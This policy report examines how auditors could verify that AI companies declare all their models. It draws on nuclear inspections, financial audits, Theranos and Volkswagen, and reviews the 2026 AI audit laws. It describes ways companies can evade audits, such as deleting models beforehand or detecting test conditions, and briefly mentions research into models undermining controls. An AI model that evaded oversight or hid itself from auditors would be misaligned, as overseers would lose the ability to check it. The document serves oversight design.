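An AI auditor could ask cloud providers how many chips the company rented, chip suppliers how many it bought, and large customers which versions of a model they use. A customer might well mention a variant that the company left off its list. But cloud providers are less independent than banks, because some have invested in the AI companies that rent their chips. And if a company owns its data centres, the auditor has no cloud provider to ask.

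### When the company refuses access

Financial auditors have standard ways to report that they could not see something. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), an auditor's report must either give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or state that the auditor cannot give one. The kind of report depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects:

| Problem | Serious, but limited to part of the accounts | Serious and widespread |
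|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: accurate except for this part | Adverse opinion: the accounts are misleading |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion: accurate except for what the auditor could not check | Disclaimer: no opinion |

If an auditor cannot watch the stock-taking but can establish by other means that the goods exist, the report need not mention the missed stock-taking. A client's refusal to allow a check is more serious. ISA 705, an international auditing standard, requires the auditor to ask managers to lift the restriction and, if they won't, to tell the people who oversee them. If the missing evidence could affect much of the accounts, the auditor must resign where possible or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they cannot give one. American auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly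 restricts the audit.

A disclaimer is milder than an adverse inference, in which the auditor would assume the worst about whatever the company withheld. It still puts pressure on the company because lenders and stock exchanges expect audited accounts. METR had no standard wording for the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and no lender or regulator expected a clean opinion. A shared scale would help readers compare reports, but it would put little pressure on a company whose customers and investors don't care about the result.

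### Iraq's undeclared weapons programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. Its agreements covered all the nuclear material in a country, but before 1991 its inspectors mainly checked what the country had declared. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, blames this in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) on a widespread belief that countries would keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

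Iraq had made that promise and was breaking it. Thome (1992) recalls that the IAEA's knowledge of Iraq came from inspecting the declared Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Iraq hid a weapons programme for a decade and did much of the early work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. At a meeting recorded by the IAEA in 1991, Australia's delegate cited evidence that Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in facilities under inspection.

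After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons. Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, describe how its declarations grew:

| Iraq's declaration | What it covered | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Nothing | The Security Council's order |
| Revised soon afterwards | Sites and material the IAEA already knew about | The IAEA pointed out that these obviously counted |
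| 7 July 1991 | Uranium enrichment by several methods, but no weapons | Inspectors tracked hidden equipment to an army barracks |
| After August 1995 | A weapons programme, eventually in more than 2,000 pages | The minister in charge left the country |

The declarations mostly disclosed only what inspectors could already prove or were about to learn, so each new one gave them little reason to think it was the last. An AI auditor could run into the same problem by telling a company about a missing model before asking for a corrected list. The company might then add only that model.

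Documents helped inspectors fill many of the gaps. In September 1991, inspectors found trunks of technical reports in a building in Baghdad. Iraqi officials seized the reports and returned them hours later with some missing. The trunks held about 1,300 of the programme's 1,574 reports. Baute writes that inspectors understood Iraq's filing procedures well enough to insist on the missing reports, and they eventually obtained almost the whole set.

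These methods could also support a truthful denial. By March 2003, inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Many people did not believe them, but the American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict them.

Iraq led inspectors to change what they tried to establish in other countries. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, former IAEA staff recall settling on the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the director general's office. They debated whether correctness already implied completeness and decided it did not. A declaration is correct if the country has what it lists, and complete if the country has listed everything it should.

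In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a country provides more information about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places. The agency also began to examine each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. It can now compare declarations with satellite images, trade records and particles wiped from surfaces.

Even so, the agency often can't confirm that a country's declaration is complete. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. An AI auditor could make the same distinction between "the models we were shown are safe" and "we looked for others and found no sign of any".

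### Checking South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, then dismantled them and in 1991 agreed to inspections. It gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and sites without mentioning that some of the uranium had been in bombs. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check that the list was complete.

Inspectors could weigh the uranium in the vault, but they also needed to know how much South Africa had ever made. Uranium has a rare form, uranium-235, which bombs need. An enrichment plant divides ordinary uranium into a small amount that is rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium, which contains little of it. The plant doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount going in should equal the amount coming out plus whatever remains inside.

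Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 710 kg of uranium-235. The country declares 400 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 360 kg of uranium-235. The other 350 kg should be in the 99.6 tonnes of depleted uranium, which would make it about 0.35% uranium-235. If tests find only 0.30%, about 50 kg is missing, and the country may have a secret stock. But a measurement error of 0.02 percentage points would be 20 kg, about enough for one bomb of the kind Iraq was designing.

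Inspectors in South Africa found that the material balance for the plant that made the country's bomb uranium did not add up, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The plant had measured its enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, because it was worth so little. An AI company may similarly keep good records of its main training runs and poor records of failed runs and small experiments, and the resulting gap could be innocent.

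So the inspectors compared the plant's declared output with records of electricity use, equipment availability and material transfers, and found them consistent. After four more visits and a closer study of shutdown periods, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the gap had shrunk enough for normal uncertainty to explain it. It also reported that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

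The inspectors were lucky to have the records, because the agreement required South Africa to keep them for only five years and it had kept about 15 years' worth. The inspectors checked that the records were authentic. According to staff who took part in PNNL's conversations, laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink and agreed on the results. One inspector, who had worked through the records with a hand calculator, never doubted them because they showed the plant operators' personal quirks, which would have been hard to fake.

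In March 1993, South Africa announced that it had once possessed nuclear weapons. A senior inspector said that the International Atomic Energy Agency would otherwise have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

The inspectors had also come close to physical evidence. In 1992, acting on a tip, they visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari. They saw a metal building that South African officials described as a store and workshop, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. Their report was accurate, but it did not mention the two test shafts that South Africa had drilled at Vastrap in the 1970s before abandoning the site.

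South Africa's list of uranium described what the country had on 30 September 1991. By then it had melted down its bombs and returned the uranium to its atomic energy corporation, so leaving out the bombs did not make the list incomplete. Similarly, an AI company could delete a dangerous model the day before an audit and truthfully list every model it has. The auditor would also need to ask which models the company used to have.

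Some doubts remained even though South Africa was about as cooperative as a country could be. It had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents by the day before the announcement, and it had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme. Destroying bomb designs is sensible, and the inspectors recommended destroying more, but this left less evidence for anyone checking the inspectors' work. In *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (October 1993), Cochran still estimated an unexplained difference of about two bombs' worth of material.

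Inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration and asked to visit two undeclared sites, where they hoped to sample nuclear waste. North Korea refused. Without its cooperation, the agency could not establish what had happened, but in April 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council for breaking its agreement.

### Preparing for the inspector

An inspected company can also control what an inspector sees. Theranos, an American blood-testing company, ran two laboratories in the same building, one with ordinary commercial machines and the other with its own unreliable devices. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, a state inspector who visited in 2013 saw only the laboratory with commercial machines, while managers told staff not to enter or leave the other one. The inspector found minor problems. Theranos did use the commercial machines for patients,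 but inspecting them could not show whether the devices that had made the company famous worked. Former employees later helped to expose the problems with those devices by talking to a journalist and complaining to regulators.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests without hiding any of its cars. It programmed diesel cars to recognise an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn their pollution controls up fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and found that they emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

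Further laboratory tests would also have come back clean, because the software detected the test conditions. The researchers succeeded because the software did not detect their tests. An AI auditor can try something similar by using ordinary customer accounts, but this works only for models that are available to customers.

### How well these methods carry over to AI

Inspectors could check South Africa's uranium because atoms that enter a plant have to end up somewhere. Similarly, a hidden large training run should show up as a large gap in compute accounting, because it needs many scarce chips for a long time. But compute accounting could miss a copied or adapted model, because copying a finished model takes almost no computing power and adapting one for a customer may take very little.

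Suppose a company used 100 million chip-hours in a year and an auditor can account for 98% of them. The remaining 2 million are too few for an undeclared training run of 20 million chip-hours, but enough for 200 customer variants that took 10,000 each. The nuclear method is therefore much better at finding a hidden frontier training run than at finding the nine undeclared versions in the earlier example, most of which probably came from the same run.

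AI also leaves fewer physical traces. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but can't detect chips that way. Nor does a deleted model leave particles that an inspector could collect by swabbing a wall. Large data centres are easier to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving most AI chips into declared facilities, and expects intelligence agencies to know already where the large ones are. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the number of sites need not be an obstacle. But a private auditor has no intelligence agency, and a company could hide work inside a known site, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha.

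Some researchers think the comparison with nuclear inspection fails for a different reason. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector must be as capable as an AI system to verify what the system can do, a problem that uranium inspectors don't have. These are serious problems for judging whether a model is safe, but they matter less for checking whether a company's list is complete, because an auditor can discover that a model exists, or that thousands of chips ran an unexplained job for three weeks, without understanding the model.

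Speed may be a bigger obstacle. Financial auditors examine a year that has already ended, and the IAEA took almost two years to reach its main conclusions about South Africa. An AI company can change its models every week, so auditors would have to collect records continuously, before the company had a reason to tidy them up or delete them.

Financial auditors also know what a complete set of accounts should contain, because accounting rules define it, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of whole AI systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Until someone decides which checkpoints and variants a company must list, it can leave many out without making a false statement.

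Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where a nuclear method would fail for AI, because understanding why it would fail is also informative. The distinction between correct and complete declarations seems to apply well to AI, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on it in its framework for checking compliance with AI treaties.

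Letting companies check themselves has proved risky in other industries. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated so much work to Boeing that the company certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Food safety works better when farms, processing plants and government inspectors each test the same milk, since one may catch what another missed or concealed.

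Brundage and colleagues also warn that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but the public often takes a clean audit to mean there is no fraud. The researchers conclude that AI auditors should either state which kinds of deception they did not try to rule out, or invest in unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties for lying. The first option is much cheaper, but it leaves readers to judge whether the company would deceive an auditor.

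## What do the laws and agreements of 2026 make companies declare?

The rules in force or about to start make AI companies declare a good deal about the models they release, but much less about the models they keep to themselves. Neither California's law nor Illinois's nor the main federal bill requires a company to give anyone a full list of its models.

| | What the company must declare | Who decides what counts | Who can look further | Largest fine for a false or incomplete statement | Status |
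|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on released models, summaries of internal risk assessments, incidents | The law sets a compute threshold; the company decides which modified versions count | The law creates no inspector | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus owners and contacts | The law, and rules from a state regulator | Depends on the regulator's rules | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
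| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus materials for an auditor | As in California | A yearly auditor | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | The Act and the European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
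| FRONTIER Act | As in Illinois, plus anything a licensed assessor reasonably needs | A federal official | Auditors, assessors and the government | $1 million per day | Bill, in committee in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Nothing specific | The companies | An auditor each company hires | None | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

### Which of the twelve versions must a company report?

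California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

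Take the company from the earlier example, which had twelve versions of its model. If all twelve are above the compute threshold, SB 53 would treat them roughly like this:

| Version | Does the company have to publish a report on it? |
|---|---|
| Flagship, cheaper version, programmers' version | Yes, if each is new or substantially modified |
| Three customer variants | Only if the company considers them substantially modified |
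| Partner preview | Yes, unless the partner has it mainly for testing or development |
| Two earlier checkpoints, helpful-only version | No |
| Research model, internal coding agent | No, but the state may receive a summary of their risks |

So the company might report on seven versions, or on three or fewer. Much of the difference depends on its own safety framework, where it describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It could decide in good faith that a customer variant with weaker guardrails is a minor modification, and then nobody outside the company would read about that variant. A cheaper model that the company trained separately with less computing power could fall below the threshold and need no report.

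The law partly covers internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

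This duty covers only assessments the company has done, so a company that has assessed its coding agent but not its research model can leave the research model out. It can't avoid assessments altogether, because it must follow a framework that covers internal risks, but it writes that framework itself. The public cannot request the summaries, because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act.

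An outsider can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations looks much like one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the company holds the compute records. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because from 2027 the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify which developers the law covers.

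### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it probably covers what a company tells an auditor. A manager who said "these are all our models" while hiding a dangerous one would be taking a legal risk.

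The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This sensibly separates error from deceit. A company with decent records that forgets one customer variant has a good defence, while one that keeps no records might struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators added this exemption while amending the bill, and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for and only large developers have to pay.

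A company's silence about a model may not count as a statement. One objection in the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* is that the ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less so for frameworks and model reports, which companies must publish. In an audit, a cautious lawyer might advise staff to answer only the question asked, which could leave the auditor with an accurate but incomplete list.

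SB 53's rules on redaction are better than the terms METR accepted in its spring pilot, which let companies remove material without noting it in the text. Under SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules apply only to documents the law requires, so they wouldn't have covered METR's voluntary reports.

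Nobody has the job of checking a company's declaration against its models. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect models or question staff. In practice, the state would depend on an employee coming forward or on the Attorney General investigating after something went wrong.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is less strict than the original. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE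 Act)* says the original would have let the Attorney General read each company's unredacted safety protocol. In the final version, companies report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead.

That office can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, and this power may be the most useful part of the law. If the office decides that companies are leaving out too many customer variants, it may be able to require more detail without a new statute. Companies must also file a disclosure statement, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes its contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for private companies, owners. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The new office and the Attorney General share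 enforcement, according to Davis Polk.

Illinois copied most of this in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is the only one of the three state laws to require an independent audit, which large developers must arrange every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification.

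The company hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may forbid notes and copies and make the auditor read everything on its premises.

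The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Still, the law requires the company to publish a report on every new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys. An auditor can't check this without knowing what the company has deployed, so the law gives the auditor a good reason to demand a full list of released models and to look for any missing from it.

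However, the access clause mentions only materials, not staff or computer systems. An auditor who wanted to interview engineers or run a model would have to argue that the audit was impossible otherwise. The auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, but the Act does not explicitly require it to describe what the company refused to show. A financial auditor who was refused information might have to withhold an opinion.

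State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions, so they would have trouble judging whether the company had redacted too much.

Two other states, Virginia and California, are working on who may audit AI, but this work does not yet add to what companies must declare. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes Virginia's HB 797, which tells a state commission to study licensing for auditors. In California, SB 813 would bring interested parties together to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI.

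### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives public officials the strongest powers of any of these laws. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including details of training and computing power, and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office asks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, and report serious incidents.

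If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access through the company's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Act lets it fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or through negligence. This is the only one of the laws here whose main penalty explicitly mentions incompleteness.

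The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came out, but the Act's obligations apply whether or not a company signs.

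Internal deployment is again the weak point. The Act's main duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a model it uses only for its own research can fall outside them, even if that is its most capable model. The Commission also has to suspect something before it can ask a precise question, although the wording of the penalty gives it good reason to ask broad ones.

### The FRONTIER Act

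The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give auditors better access than any state law does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action in early September. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the bill. The company had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

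The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The assessor would report at least every six months.

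Both kinds of auditor would be entitled to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else they reasonably needed. The assessor's report would have to describe any material limit on access, and it would go to the government and the company at the same time. Officials could read the unredacted report, order an extra assessment, and review any redaction that seemed too broad. A federal official would also write the criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, which California leaves each company to decide.

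The access rule has a gap, though. The company must give the assessor access "upon request", but an assessor can't request a model it has never heard of, so a company could omit its research model without refusing any request. The assessor could get around this by asking for a list of every model the company had trained or run in the past six months. If the company then left a model off the list, it would be withholding information the assessor had asked for, and the bill sets a fine of up to $1 million a day for denying access.

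The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it applies only to the reports that companies publish on their models, and only to what they do knowingly. But it is wider in that it also forbids them to "convey a false impression", which could cover an accurate but misleading sentence.

Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had approved, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This immunity would encourage firms to enter a risky market but give them less reason to be thorough. Assessors could still lose their licences, including in some cases where a model they had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

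The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on companies in the same areas. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. The Foundation for American Innovation, which otherwise thinks well of the new bill, says an earlier draft drew substantial criticism for overriding state law. For audits, giving up these state powers would probably be worthwhile if Congress passed the bill as written, because the federal auditor would see more than the Illinois one, but it would not be if Congress kept the clause and weakened the audits.

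### What a false declaration could cost

The maximum fines differ by a factor of several hundred. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue hides an unsafe model for 200 days, and a court treats this as one continuing violation. As in the earlier example, hiding the model is worth $200 million, which the company forfeits if it is caught.

| Law | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to deter the company |
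|---|---|---|
| California; Illinois or New York, first violation | $1 million | 99.5% |
| Illinois or New York, later violation | $3 million | 98.5% |
| FRONTIER Act | $200 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 25% |

These figures leave out damage to the company's reputation. Courts and regulators often impose less than the maximum, but each false report might count as a separate violation. Even so, a company that considered only the state fines would have almost no reason to be honest. Another advantage of the federal bill's daily fine is that it keeps adding up until the company corrects its declaration.

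### The White House accord

In an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire an auditor well before any American law requires them to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

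The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Semafor reported them that day, and the White House published them on X in the evening. According to Stan, each company agreed that by 31 December it must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

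The companies commit only to hiring an external auditor, so presumably each will choose its own. The listed commitments don't specify which models the auditor may examine, how much access it gets, or who will read the findings. Stan points out that they also set no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that tests one public model through black-box access.

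The government also can't do much if a company breaks the accord. Semafor called it "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The White House could embarrass a company that hired no auditor, but it would find it harder to criticise one that hired a weak auditor, because the commitments set no standard for a good one.

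Under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote its promise of a yearly external audit into its safety framework would have to keep that promise, because the law penalises companies that don't follow their own frameworks. A company that announced a thorough audit when its auditor had seen very little might also violate the law by making a misleading statement about how it manages risk. The companies could show that they are serious by publishing their auditors' terms of access.

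### Trust first, verify later

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The researchers argue that regulating too early could lock in bad policies, that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm, and that a law that produces evidence helps with both problems. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

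This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, but the law requires companies to publish a lot while giving the state very few ways to verify it. The Carnegie researchers themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect new problems if AI comes to automate AI research. The most important models would then be internal ones, which SB 53 covers least.

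Requiring audits won't help much if the audits are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks are important.

If the Attorney General accused a company of misleading the public, even a weak audit could protect it, because the company could present a clean result as evidence that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the company had itself picked three of its twelve versions for the audit, the result might help its legal defence more than it helped anyone worried about the other nine.

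There may also be too few auditors. METR has about 35 employees, and six companies are supposed to hire an auditor within weeks. The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with a shortage in mind, because it would give the largest companies a year to hire an assessor after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. It would also require a yearly study of how many assessors exist and how independent they are. Registration rules like California's should keep out some incompetent firms, but at first they may make the shortage worse.

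Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Even a $2 million audit would equal 0.4% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that Illinois requires to have one. Complying with several overlapping state laws, which Levi and colleagues describe as a growing patchwork, is a more serious burden. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws nearly identical in their definitions and requirements apart from the audit, so a company that prepares one careful declaration should be able to reuse most of it for all three.

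## Which audit rules would make auditors depend less on the company's honesty?

An auditor who examines only what a company offers has to trust the company about everything else. Giving the auditor more access reduces this dependence, but it costs money and exposes secrets. Taking a decision away from the company, such as which models the auditor tests, can reduce the dependence at almost no cost.

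### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and for how long:

| Level | Main access | Length | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; written representations | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
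| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems; compute records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

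The researchers made these estimates in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain. For the AAL-3 and AAL-4 dates, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

The levels also differ in what they can detect:

| Level | Should detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undeclared systems; any deliberate concealment |
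| AAL-2 | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Undeclared systems; long-running concealment; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment, including undeclared major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

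In an AAL-1 audit of the company that declared three of its twelve versions, the auditor would test those three and accept the company's word about the rest. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor would rely mostly on direct evidence and might find a fourth version in the compute records. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so a company that wanted to hide the other nine versions probably could.

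AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor could expect to catch such a company, because the auditor can look anywhere and would see large training runs as they happen. But Brundage and colleagues give the example conclusion that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold, so the auditor could still miss a hidden customer variant that took little computing power. They write that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

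Only AAL-4 is meant for an auditee determined to deceive. It could be used, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The recommendation was realistic in January 2026, when AAL-3 looked very difficult at best. But even if every company followed it, auditors would still have to trust companies to list their own models.

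### Has any audit gone beyond AAL-1?

As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have been rated AAL-2 or higher. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close in some ways, because METR saw compute records and interviewed staff. But METR ran no unreleased models, and it was studying the speed of Anthropic's research, not the company's safety as a whole. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic since October may bring it nearer to AAL-2.

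In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a team from the non-profit lab will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and the company Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models.

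The assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This access is in places deeper than AAL-2 requires, but it is narrower because each assessor examines an agreed topic. METR will set its own priorities only "within the selected run", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI says this is its largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). That is a sensible choice, but METR has to take OpenAI's word that no other run is larger.

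Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI picked good assessors, but concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI had already published the areas and principles it wanted outside assessors to work to, as Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported in September. A company that knows its own systems can give useful advice on what to test, but it could also steer assessors away from a weak spot.

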